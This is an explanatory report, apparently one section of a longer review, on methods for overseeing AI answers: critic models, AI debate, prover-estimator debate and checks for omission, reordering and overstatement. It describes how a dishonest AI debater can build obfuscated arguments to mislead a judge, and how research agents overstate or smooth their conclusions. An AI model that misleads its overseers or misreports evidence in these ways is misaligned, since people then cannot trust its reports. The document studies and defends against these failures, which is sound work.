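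The author argued for its answer in both conditions. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, no critic responded. In the other, a critic, which was the same model as the author, read the answer and chose whether to agree or disagree. This makes the comparison fairer than experiments that force a model to defend a position it would not have chosen.

The table shows how much the critic raised the judge's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for right and wrong answers. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking in reviewed cases where its verdict was correct.

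| Author and critic | Judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 (points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

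The critic helped in three pairings. In the other two, the changes were too small to distinguish from zero, and the experiment could have missed a gain of up to three to five points.

Elasky and colleagues compared the three pairings where the critic helped with the two where it didn't. All the strong models were better at judging answers than at producing them, including those in the failed pairings, so this advantage was not enough to make a critic useful. In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to test. In the failed pairings, the critic was no better at this than the judge working alone. The judge also checked less once a critic was present, and tended to summarise what the critic had written.

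In all five pairings, these two conditions either both held or both failed, so the experiment cannot show which one matters more. Elasky and colleagues call the explanation a hypothesis that fits their results.

Where the critic helped, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right answers that the judge rejected hardly changed. The critic gave the judge something definite to check, such as an input that would break the program. A second author arguing for its own answer did not have this effect in the two code pairings where the researchers tried it.

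A critic helps a better judge less. When the researchers replaced the judge in the first pairing with a model as large as the author, the gain from the critic fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the score without a critic rose from 0.69 to 0.81 while the score with one stayed near 0.84.

The judge's instructions also affected the results. The original ones told it to distrust the author's defence and work through its own example. Simpler instructions improved the smaller judge's results without a critic, and the gain from adding one shrank to 7.3 points. In a sample of cases where the author and critic were both right but the judge disagreed, the judge had often made up a counterexample, sometimes with arithmetic mistakes.

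Almost all of the gain came from the critic's first message. When Elasky and colleagues left out the later rebuttals, the judge in the successful pairings gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. They suggest that one independent critique before the verdict may be enough, at least for judging a finished answer. Exchanges over several rounds have other purposes, and training a model against its critic raises problems that this experiment did not test.

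Elasky and colleagues do not claim that the results carry over to soft tasks. They hope a critic could, for example, bring out a hidden assumption in a research proposal, but they leave that to future work. A judge can test an objection to a program on a particular input, but has no similar way to test the objection that a memo puts too much weight on one neighbouring town.

They also recommend testing in advance whether the critic judges answers better than the judge does. This requires answers already known to be right or wrong. For soft answers, a checker could plant faults in a few sound memos and see whether the critic finds them and whether the judge confirms them. The result would apply only to the kinds of fault the checker planted.

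### What a human judge should see

People also have to decide how far to rely on a model's help. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) studied this with people who checked whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI assistant could search the web, select quotations as evidence, explain its reasoning, give a verdict and state its confidence.

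The assistant was right about 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for people working alone. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority verdict of several people. Jain and colleagues concentrated on these sentences because people could still improve on the assistant there. They recruited separate groups for ten conditions, one without help and nine with different parts of the assistant's output.

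Of the forms of help tested, only showing people the search results and selected quotations, without the assistant's reasoning or verdict, clearly raised accuracy. People given this help were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for people without help. Their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the assistant's hidden verdict was correct, and the quotations did not measurably lower it when the verdict was wrong.

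Showing both the reasoning and the verdict had larger effects, both good and bad. When the assistant was right, people were right about 85% of the time. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help, so they were adopting its mistakes. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Showing a verdict with a confidence score had a similar harmful effect. Showing two opposing arguments neither misled nor helped people, and Jain and colleagues suspect that many ignored the long text.

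The benefit did not last. In a later round, when the raters had more practice, those without help were right 82.7% of the time on the full set of sentences. On the difficult sentences, the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing raters the full output with verdicts and confidence scores made them less accurate.

In the study by Elasky and colleagues, successful judges ended up about as accurate as the critic and seemed to gain by relying on it. These results differ because their critics were better than the judges, while the assistant was worse than people on the sentences that Jain and colleagues selected. Following a critic makes sense only if it is better than the judge, and with a soft answer the judge usually doesn't know whether it is. It is therefore safer to show the council the critic's quotations and sources first, and its opinion of the memo later or not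 at all.

### Critics of research papers

Peer review is the closest thing to a large test of critique on work that rests on judgment. Reviewers assess whether a paper's evidence supports its conclusions and whether the question was worth asking, and experts often disagree. Kim and colleagues mention that the AAAI conference has already had AI review all 22,977 submissions to its main programme for 2026.

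In one study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. On a measure that combined correctness, significance and evidence, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer. The other two models did about as well as that reviewer. The models made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewers, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported.

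The format probably helped the models. They had to quote evidence and could make at most five criticisms of each paper, so they could leave out their weakest ones. The human reviewers had no such instructions and averaged about nine criticisms. The result is still impressive, and it suggests that it is sensible to ask for a short list with evidence.

Kim and colleagues also found that a human reviewer raised about 26% of the points that another human reviewer of the same paper raised, and an AI reviewer raised about 27% of them. About a quarter of the AI criticisms concerned issues that no human reviewer had mentioned. If expert reviewers miss most of each other's points, a critic's failure to find a particular fault is weak evidence that the fault isn't there.

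The AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped with one another in 21% of cases, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers. Most of their incorrect criticisms arose because they did not know the customary methods of a specialised field, lost track of material in long papers, or exaggerated minor problems. *Beyond Human-Likeness*, a 2026 comparison of human and AI reviews, notes in its survey of earlier work that models also seem limited in judging whether research is new. The survey also cites an experiment at the ICLR conference in 2025 in which feedback from a model made human reviewers' comments more specific and easier to act on.

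Human and AI reviewers may also focus on different faults. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), the models criticised weak comparisons with other methods particularly often, while people criticised computing costs more. A council that relies on one critic may get mainly the kinds of criticism that critic tends to make.

Ratings like those of Kim and colleagues can't show how many faults nobody found, so Litvak planted errors in ten papers. Individual systems caught between 30 and 71 of them, and all the systems together, including two commercial review services, caught 93. The highest-scoring model, GPT-5.5, made 512 comments to catch its 71 errors. Nobody checked whether the other comments were right, and some may have identified real problems in the original papers. Another model decided which comments matched the planted errors, and Litvak only spot-checked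 its decisions.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) measured false alarms, which Litvak had not. A panel examined the complaints that nine systems made about 15 papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, none with planted errors. For most systems, fewer than one complaint in ten was clearly false, though some of the others may have been too trivial to be worth making. Complaints about mathematics were false much more often. Among the leading models, the panel judged 30% of mathematical complaints false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general complaints. These results suggest that a judge should redo a calculation before accepting a critic's claim that it is wrong.

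The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all omissions. For example, Litvak had removed one paper's statements that the researchers had registered their plans in advance and reported all their measures. A careful reviewer would ask about unreported measures, but none of the systems did. The critic that Saunders and colleagues trained could often point out what a summary had left out, but it could compare the summary with the full passage. A critic of the library memo has no such source unless somebody provides one. The branch's annual report, or a list of what people use the building for, might be enough for the critic to bring up the internet access.

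## Letting author and critic argue before a judge

In a debate, unlike a simple critique, the author can reply to the critic. The critic then responds, and a judge decides who is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Elasky and colleagues found that when the answer is already finished, most of the benefit may come from the critic's first message. But an exchange can also reduce a disagreement the judge can't settle to a smaller one that the judge is able to decide.

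### Narrowing the dispute

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a large change to a program. The critic claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The author traces the function step by step and gets the right value. The critic disputes one step, which relies on code that someone else wrote. The author cites the documentation for that code, and the critic answers that the company runs a different version. The judge now only has to look up the version number, without needing to understand the whole program.

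A debate about the library memo could go the same way. Suppose the critic attacks the statement that few readers would be lost, and the author defends it with further claims (all invented, like the rest of the memo):

- Close the branch.
  - The saving would pay for longer evening hours.
  - Few readers would be lost. (Disputed)
    - Lending did not fall when a neighbouring town closed a branch.
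    - Readers from the branch can easily get to the main library. (Disputed)
      - The two buildings are three miles apart.
      - A bus runs between them all evening. (Disputed)

The judge checks the bus timetable and doesn't have to estimate how many readers the town would lose. If the last bus leaves at half past five, the author loses the point about the bus, which weakens the two disputed claims that depend on it.

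The timetable matters to the recommendation only to the extent that each claim depends on the one below it. If most readers drive, a critic who shows that the bus is missing has barely weakened the recommendation. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano deal with this by adding a question to every round: given the replies so far, which answer to the main question is better? A debater who thinks the details are correct but misleading can pursue that question instead. Some disputes, such as whether longer hours matter more than a library within walking distance, never come down to something as easy to check as a timetable.

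*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a stricter form of debate, using the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The author writes out every step of the review, including many small judgments such as whether a particular study's methods have a clear flaw. The critic points to one step. The judge checks only that step, however long the review is, and accepts the whole review if the step is right. This works only if the author can write everything out and the critic can find any wrong step.

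### People and models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people recruited online. The questions covered ten scientific and technical topics that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and quantum computers. Each question offered a true and a false statement. In a pair about American policy in the 1970s, one statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the other was that it paid for research into them and gave up because they weren't viable.

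A judge chose one of two statements and gave a confidence score, read a debate and then chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, each with three turns of up to 100 words. In the consultancy condition, Claude Opus 4.5 argued for one statement, either the true or the false one, and the judge could ask it questions. The researchers also gave debates to AI models weaker than the debaters. The table shows how often judges were right before and after.

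| Judge | Format | Right before | Right after | Statistically significant change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (92) | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| People (80) | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Debate | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| GPT-4o | Debate | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% | Yes |
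| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

For people, the result is encouraging but less decisive than the first row suggests. The debate group started ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve, and with groups this small the final scores of 57.6% and 48.8% could differ by chance. The direction of the changes is better evidence. After a debate, 19 people switched from the wrong statement to the right one and only 4 switched the other way. After a consultancy, 16 switched to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one. Consultancy also raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, although they were no more accurate. A council that hears only from the memo's author may likewise become more confident without becoming more accurate.

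Even after a debate, people were wrong 42% of the time. The researchers did somewhat better by combining the votes of three people who had read the same debate and giving more weight to confident votes. The combined answers were right 65.3% of the time, up from 45.8% before the debate. Having people discuss the question after the debate added nothing. In a larger pool of judges who had read debates, 75.0% of those whose confidence was at least 85 were right, compared with 61.3% of all judges, but only about 28% of the pool was that confident.

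The models' results are mixed, and the drop for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, is severe. One likely reason is that the larger models had already learned most of the facts in training, so the debates could add little. The researchers also instructed some models to hold a false belief about the topic. Under that instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right statement 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 3.5% to 20.2%. These figures are hard to interpret because a model that sticks to the false belief may be following its instructions.

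When a panel of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach agreement after a debate, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, mainly because panels that started with a correct majority gave it up. Panels of seven that mixed models and personas improved from 58.3% to 64.3% when they discussed the debate. A panel of model judges should probably mix models and not be required to agree.

Earlier experiments on debate, which Carro and colleagues summarise, seemed to contradict one another, and much of the disagreement comes from whether the judge could see the source text. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) hid the text from the judge and let the debaters quote from it, and debate helped. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tested tasks where the debaters had no text that the judge lacked, and there debate did not reliably beat a judge who answered the question directly. When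 the text is hidden, a dishonest debater's opponent can show the judge passages the judge has never seen, whereas debaters can only help the judge reason better about a text that is already visible. Most councillors could read everything behind a library memo but won't, so they fall between these two cases.

### Questions without known answers

Every question in the 2026 study had a known answer, because the researchers needed one to measure accuracy. They left out politically divisive topics, where people hold stronger opinions, because these often have no agreed answer. A debate might change people's minds on such a topic, but that wouldn't show that their judgment had improved.

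Carro and colleagues had tested debate on subjective questions a year earlier, in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025). They measured which position each model favoured, then described a judge who held the opposite view and let the model choose a side. The models tended to choose the judge's side. They were more persuasive when defending their original position, yet in direct comparisons their arguments for the other position were rated higher in quality. When the debaters spoke in turn, the second speaker had a significant advantage.

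None of this shows whether debate improves verdicts on soft answers, but it does suggest how to run a debate. The debaters should not know what the council already thinks. They should write each round at the same time, without seeing the other's latest message, as in Carro and colleagues' later debates. The checker should assign the sides so that someone argues against the view the council is expected to like.

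Other studies come close to testing debate on subjective questions. Carro and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Rahman and colleagues on claims about COVID-19 and climate change that people dispute even though the answers are established. They also cite Shi and colleagues (2024), who had people read debates between several AI personas on controversial issues. The debates did not shift opinions more than ordinary search results did, though they gave some protection to people especially prone to favour evidence for their own side. For a recommendation such as closing a library, the case for debate still rests on how it narrows disputes and on experiments with factual questions.

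### Arguments with a fault that nobody can find

Narrowing works only if the critic can tell where the argument goes wrong. Barnes and Christiano tested debates between people in 2020, mostly on physics questions, and found that the critic often can't. A dishonest debater can build what they call an obfuscated argument, in which both sides know the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the faulty step.

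Suppose a risk assessment reaches its conclusion through 100 steps, all of which have to be right. If each step is 99% likely to be right and the errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A judge could find every step convincing and still have good reason to doubt the conclusion. If exactly one step is wrong, a judge who checks one step at random has a 1% chance of finding it, and would have to check 50 steps for a 50% chance.

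A critic is supposed to save the judge this work by pointing to the faulty step. Barnes and Christiano give a simple example of why the critic may be unable to. Mathematicians can show that a certain number, hundreds of digits long, has smaller factors, but nobody can find them. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factors, and argues in two steps that there are none below some value X and none above it. The critic knows that at least one step is false, but can't reliably say which one, because anyone who could do that could also find the factors.

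They do not think this example would fool a careful judge, because the dishonest argument looks so unlike an honest one. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. To build a dishonest argument of this kind, the debater starts with an answer to defend and picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the claim is true and that it implies the answer, then defends each of these statements the same way. In a version that uses formal logic, each round doubles the number of steps and leaves exactly one of them false. After seven rounds there are 128 steps, and even the debater doesn't know which one is false.

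To the judge, this looks much like an honest argument attacked by a dishonest critic. In both cases the critic insists that there is a mistake somewhere but can't say where. Every step the judge checks in an honest argument is right, but so is almost every step in an obfuscated one. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to check thoroughly, or if it would take many faults to overturn it.

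The library memo has only eight statements, so the council can look at all of them. Obfuscated arguments are a more serious problem for an assessment that runs to hundreds of pages, and nobody knows how often they arise there. The researchers could build such arguments for every physics question they were studying, but they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the faults. Irving later wrote that follow-up experiments on debate had been too weak to detect the problem.

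Knowledge gained from experience poses a further difficulty. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often justified in being 90% sure of something without having an argument that a layperson could check step by step. A librarian who has run the branch for twenty years may know which readers would stop coming, but in a debate she gets credit only for the reasons she can spell out.

### Making the author find the error

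In the debates described so far, the critic has to find the fault. The prover-estimator protocol moves this burden to the author. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe it roughly as follows:

1. The author (the prover) splits a claim into sub-claims.
2. The critic (the estimator) gives a probability that each sub-claim is true.
3. The author picks a sub-claim where the critic's probability is supposedly wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
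4. The two repeat the process with that sub-claim, until they reach one that the judge can decide.

The author earns a reward for being right about the direction of the critic's errors, and the critic loses whatever the author gains. The author can also earn a reward along the way by using a consistency test to show that the critic's probabilities for the sub-claims do not fit the probability it gave the claim above them.

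The 100-step argument shows why this helps. Suppose one step is false and neither side knows which. The critic says so and gives each step a 99% chance of being true. If the author picks a step and says that 99% is too low, the author's reward is the step's true value (1 if true, 0 if false) minus the critic's estimate. The author therefore gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so on average the author gains nothing from an obfuscated argument. Under the older rules, the critic would have had to name the false step and would almost always have failed.

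This simplifies the protocol, which splits claims into only a few sub-claims at a time over several rounds. In the general case, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results:

- An honest author can secure a minimum average reward against any critic, provided that it can judge all the sub-claims correctly and has a stable argument.
- For any author, honest or not, some critic with moderately more computing power can limit the author's average reward to about that same minimum multiplied by the share of questions the author answers correctly.

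An author that wants a high reward therefore has to answer correctly. The results are meant for training models and hold on average over many questions. They don't guarantee that the judge picks the right side in a particular debate, so a council with one memo can't rely on them. The proof also shows only that a suitable critic exists, and its method of constructing one would require the true answers. Whether training would produce such a critic is unknown, and the paper reports no experiments with language models.

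The honest author's success depends on the argument being "stable". Suppose that all 100 steps are true, but the critic again claims that one is false somewhere and gives each a 99% chance of being true. The author can pick any step and correctly object that 99% is too low, but gains only 0.01. The critic therefore loses almost nothing by dismissing a sound argument. The protocol can't distinguish this argument from an obfuscated one, and it is designed to reject both.

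An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts cause only small doubts about its conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number, ρ. If each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. In their example, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most studies support it. With 300 studies, 200 are favourable, and a critic would have to overturn 50 of them, a quarter, to remove the majority. A doubt of one quarter about each favourable study could therefore overturn the conclusion, so ρ = 4. For a chain of 100 steps that all have to be true, a doubt of one hundredth about each step could overturn the conclusion, so ρ = 100. By the paper's formulas, the protocol then does no better than a critic who challenges steps at random.

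Beth Barnes raised this objection in the comments on the 2025 post. She admired the mathematics but did not think it should change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The stability assumption rules out any argument in which errors can build up, including mathematical proofs, and she did not think the protocol solved the examples that she and Christiano had given. Jacob Pfau, who also works on debate, replied that obfuscated arguments now threaten the protocol's usefulness but not its safety, which he considered significant progress. Barnes answered that she had always seen the problem that way, since anyone can avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, and the hard part is accepting the sound ones.

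Irving agreed with her assessment and hoped for more experiments with people and for datasets designed to expose obfuscation. The paper also defends the assumption on the grounds that people should be suspicious anyway of a conclusion that depends on many rough human judgments all being exactly right. A program could check mathematical proofs, which would leave the protocol for claims that rest on evidence.

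For much soft work this is a fair defence, since a conclusion with a 37% chance of being fully supported should fail. But it doesn't cover every case. An assessment that a chemical plant is safe may be sound only if every safeguard works, and that can't be turned into a majority vote. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper also had an error in its definition of stability, which three new co-authors found and corrected in the July 2026 version.

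Where the subject allows it, an author can make an argument more stable by adding independent evidence. The library memo relies on one neighbouring town. Suppose that a report on any one town has a 10% chance of being misleading. If the council goes by the majority of three independent reports, it has a 2.8% chance of being misled, and with five reports the chance is 0.9%. But if one consultant wrote all five, so that any mistake in one is repeated in the others, the chance is still 10%. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, an unreviewed post, works through this case and notes that checking the reports one at a time would not reveal the problem, because each is as reliable as an independent report. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a judge who is given three pieces of evidence can tell if they are independent. For the memo, the council could at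 least ask who wrote each report and where the lending figures came from.

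## What can be wrong when every part passes

Suppose the library memo passes every check. Its figures match their sources, the author's replies are consistent, and the critic's objections are wrong. The memo can still mislead the council, because most of these checks test one statement at a time, while the council acts on the impression the whole memo gives.

### What the answer leaves out

Sometimes the memo omits an important fact that appears in a source it cites for something else. Suppose the town budget gives the branch's cost as 240,000 a year and, twenty pages later, records 60,000 a year in rent from a clinic on the upper floor. The citation for the cost is accurate, and someone checking it would find the figure and stop reading. But if the town closes the branch and sells the building, it also loses the rent, so it saves only 180,000 a year. A checker can catch this by reading the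 cited sources again, looking for anything that counts against the conclusion.

Omissions of this kind are common enough to matter. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) cites the DeepTRACE audit, which found that research agents gave one-sided answers to debated questions. It also cites work on medical summaries, where models sometimes dropped a detail such as the subtype of a disease, so that a finding about some patients seemed to apply to all of them.

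A second reading won't help when the fact is in none of the sources. The checker can ask people who use the branch, or have another model list what usually matters when a town closes a library. It is better for the model to write that list before it sees the memo, since a reader who starts from the memo tends to think about the topics it raises. The list may still be incomplete.

### Order and emphasis

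The memo might contain these two sentences: "Visits to the branch fell 18% in five years. The branch now opens only three days a week." Most readers would assume that the council cut the opening days because fewer people were coming. But both sentences would also be true if the council cut the days first, in which case the cut may have caused the fall, and the case for closure is much weaker.

In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) built a test called MontageLie from texts like this. They had a model break each of 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes into a list of events. A program shuffled the list, and the model wrote a new summary by adding the events one at a time in the shuffled order, each as the next thing that happened. In their example, Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and she later goes out with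 John. In the reordered version, the outing comes first, so Amy seems to have provoked the violence.

They then tested how well existing checkers could tell the accurate summaries from the reordered ones. They measured this with AUC-ROC, the chance that a checker scores a random accurate summary above a random reordered one, so guessing gets 50%. FActScore, Min and colleagues' method, which judges atomic facts one by one, got 50.5%. AlignScore, which judges whole sentences, got 56.6%. The best result, 64.2%, came from having GPT-4o-mini compare the entire summary with the source.

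GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and the others tested were open models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. Among the Qwen3 models, scores rose from 50.9% for the smallest to 63.5% for the largest, so today's leading models would probably do better when they read the whole text. A better model is unlikely to fix a method that shows the judge one fact at a time, because both versions contain the same facts.

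It is debatable whether the reordered summaries consist only of true statements, as Zheng and colleagues say. A story told in sequence asserts the sequence, and a splitter that kept the word "then" would give the judge something false to find. Their own remedy, DoveScore, works along these lines. It separates events from descriptions, checks each one against the source, and then compares the order of the events in the two texts:

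DoveScore = *a* × (share of events supported) × (order score) + (1 − *a*) × (share of descriptions supported)

Here *a* is the proportion of facts that are events, and the order score is 1 minus the share of event pairs that are in the wrong order. Suppose a text contains eight events and two descriptions, all true, but 7 of the 28 pairs of events are reversed. The order score is 0.75 and the DoveScore is 0.8 × 1 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.80. The same text would get a perfect FActScore of 1.

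DoveScore reached 65.3%, well above FActScore with the same model but only one point above having that model read the whole summary. Its main advantage is showing where the order went wrong. A person checking a memo can get much of the same benefit by writing down the date of every event and reading them in order.

None of these scores measures emphasis. A memo could open with the saving and mention the lost readers only in a clause on the last page. One way to test for this is to ask a few people what they remember after one reading and check whether they leave out anything important to the decision.

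The same weakness affects systems that read images. *VisualMontage* (2026) found that real pictures with accurate captions could lead models to false conclusions, which later rounds of review often failed to correct.

### True statements with false implications

Even a single true sentence can mislead. Suppose the memo mentions that the neighbouring town received no complaints after it closed its branch. Readers will infer that residents didn't mind. But perhaps the town never invited comments, or the people who lost most were children, who were unlikely to complain.

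*Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) argues that strict logic is the wrong tool for finding this fault. The paper is about systems that translate a claim into a formula and accept it if it follows from verified facts. People routinely infer more from a sentence than logic permits, so a statement that follows from the facts can still lead readers to believe something that doesn't follow. For example, if the only verified fact is that tariffs for France will go up 10%, all three statements below follow from it in standard logic.

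| Statement that follows | What readers tend to infer |
|---|---|
| Tariffs for France or some other European countries will go up 10%. | Tariffs for other countries might go up. |
| If interest rates do not fall, tariffs for France will go up 10%. | If interest rates do fall, the tariffs will not go up. |
| It is possible that tariffs for France will go up 10%. | They might not go up. |

These examples look contrived, and one objection is that people who want to mislead prefer plain assertions. Chan and colleagues reply that a language model optimised to get past a logical filter might still learn to write sentences like the examples. Another suggestion is to show users the chain of logic and let them decide, but Chan and colleagues doubt that many users would read it, or notice this kind of problem if they did.

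The proposed remedy, "claim expansion", has a language model list the inferences that ordinary readers would draw from a claim. The system checks each inference against the verified facts and scores the claim by the share it can verify. If readers would draw five inferences and the facts support three, the claim scores 0.6. The method relies on language models' tendency to jump to the same conclusions as people, which engineers usually try to train out of them.

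Asking what a reader will infer is a good idea, but the scoring has problems. A claim with nine harmless implications and one disastrous one would score 0.9. The proposal also checks the inferences with formal logic, which creates a problem that Chan and colleagues themselves raise against a rival approach. People who read that the Federal Reserve might raise interest rates reasonably infer that it might not. This doesn't follow logically, so claim expansion would mark down a fair sentence. A person or a model should probably judge the inferences instead. The paper is a position paper and reports no experiments.

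Kekatos and colleagues accept that the argument shows a real limit of formal methods in fact-checking, though they think it applies less strongly to arithmetic. They add that a splitter can preserve a claim's truth but not its implications. A checker therefore needs to look for false implications in the original wording before anyone splits it.

### Conclusions stronger than the evidence

Overstatement, which Singha Roy and colleagues call smoothing, is the best measured of these faults. A claim is smoothed if it draws a conclusion from several pieces of evidence and some of that evidence supports at least part of the conclusion, but the conclusion as a whole is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants.

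In one example, a research agent concluded that image generators built from tokens, the units that language models work with, looked more promising than those built around Stable Diffusion, an established design. It cited a paper on Emu3, a token-based model. People had preferred Emu3's images to those of a Stable Diffusion model, so the citation supports the claim. But a table in the same paper shows Emu3 scoring lower on another test. Checking only for supporting evidence would pass the claim.

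Their system, SmoothScore, looks for evidence on both sides:

1. A model extracts the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, and keeps their hedges and stated scope.
2. A support agent reads every document the report cites and copies out findings that support each conclusion.
3. A sceptic agent reads the same documents for findings that contradict, limit or qualify it, including the success of rival approaches.
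4. A model groups the findings by topic, such as cost or accuracy, so that the judge compares like with like.
5. A judge model reads the conclusion with all the grouped findings and scores it from 1 to 5.

The score depends on the smallest change that would make the claim faithful to the evidence.

| Score | Change needed | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Nothing important |
| 2 | Add a caveat | A minor exception or limit is missing |
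| 3 | Revise the scope, comparison or confidence | An important qualification is missing |
| 4 | Narrow or rebalance the conclusion | The claim is decisive where the evidence is mixed |
| 5 | Replace the conclusion | The claim is fundamentally misleading |

The judge is instructed not to count quotations for and against a claim, because the evidence needed to refute it depends on how much it asserts. One sound counterexample refutes a claim that something always works, but several failures don't refute a claim that it can work.

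Singha Roy and colleagues tested seven systems on 125 research questions from four datasets, and the systems produced about 5,700 conclusions. Four of the systems were general-purpose models with web search. The others were Google's research agent, Gemini Deep Research, and two open research agents, DR Tulu and QUEST. The table shows each system's lowest and highest result across the four datasets.

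| System | Claims scoring 3 or more | Claims scoring 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% | 2–4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% | 1–3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% | 3–8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% | 5–9% |
| DR Tulu | 59–68% | 7–13% |
| QUEST | 55–73% | 12–23% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 22–35% |

At least 22% of claims were materially overstated for every system on every dataset. Most of these overstated claims scored 3, which means the main point is defensible with the missing qualification added.

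The overstatements took three common forms. Some reports combined separate findings into a conclusion that nobody had tested, for example that three ways of making a model cheaper to run would work together. Some turned a result from one setting into a general rule. Others treated an open question as settled, including one that said a new technique "fundamentally resolves" a problem with uneven data when the evidence showed only that it reduced the problem. Singha Roy and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Peters and Chin-Yee of about 4,900 summaries of scientific texts, in which models were nearly five times as likely as people to overgeneralise.

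One likely cause is that the agents rarely opened the documents they cited. On the largest dataset, Luna opened 19% of them and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna otherwise relied on extracts from search results, typically under 600 characters, which are rarely long enough to include a study's limitations. The researchers gave both models the full text of their cited documents, instructions to match their claims to the evidence, or both. The table shows the share of claims that scored 3 or more.

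| | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 29% | 61% |
| Instructions only | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents only | 23% | 51% |
| Both | 12% | 25% |

Together the two changes removed more than half of the overstated claims, and neither did nearly as well alone. Anyone who commissions a memo could ask for both. But SmoothScore penalises only claims that are too strong, so a model that hedged everything would score well even though the council would learn little from its memo.

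### How reliable the overstatement scores are

Two of the paper's three authors scored 73 claims from three systems by the same rubric, without knowing which system had written each claim. They gave the same score 58% of the time and came within one point of each other 96% of the time. GPT-5, the judge in the main experiment, agreed with the first annotator about as well as the two annotators agreed with each other, giving the same score 56% of the time and coming within one point 93% of the time.

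This gives only limited reassurance about the headline percentages, because the first annotator gave a score of 3 or more to only 62% of the claims that the judge scored that high. The judge also seems to exaggerate the differences between systems. On the same claims, the annotator's averages were 1.96 for Luna and 2.71 for Gemini Deep Research, a gap of 0.75, while the judge's were 1.71 and 3.04, a gap of 1.33.

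Other judges gave quite different scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the annotator exactly 27% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 19%, and both scored claims more harshly. All the judges ranked the three systems in the same order, including the two judges from competitors of OpenAI, which made both GPT-5 and Luna. The top and bottom places are therefore fairly reliable, but a figure such as 93% depends on the judge.

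A separate test suggests that the evidence SmoothScore collects is useful. The researchers had Luna and Sonnet 5 revise their reports, then marked the revisions against criteria experts had written for each question. Revising without new material raised the marks by about one point or less. Revising with the collected evidence raised them by 4.4 points for Luna and 12.0 for Sonnet 5, slightly more than revising with the full documents, which were five to ten times as long.

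SmoothScore compares a report only with the documents it cites, so a report with a one-sided choice of sources could still get a perfect score.

### Evidence that shares an error

A conclusion can also be too strong, even when every piece of evidence is sound, if its author treats related pieces of evidence, such as several town reports by the same consultant, as independent.

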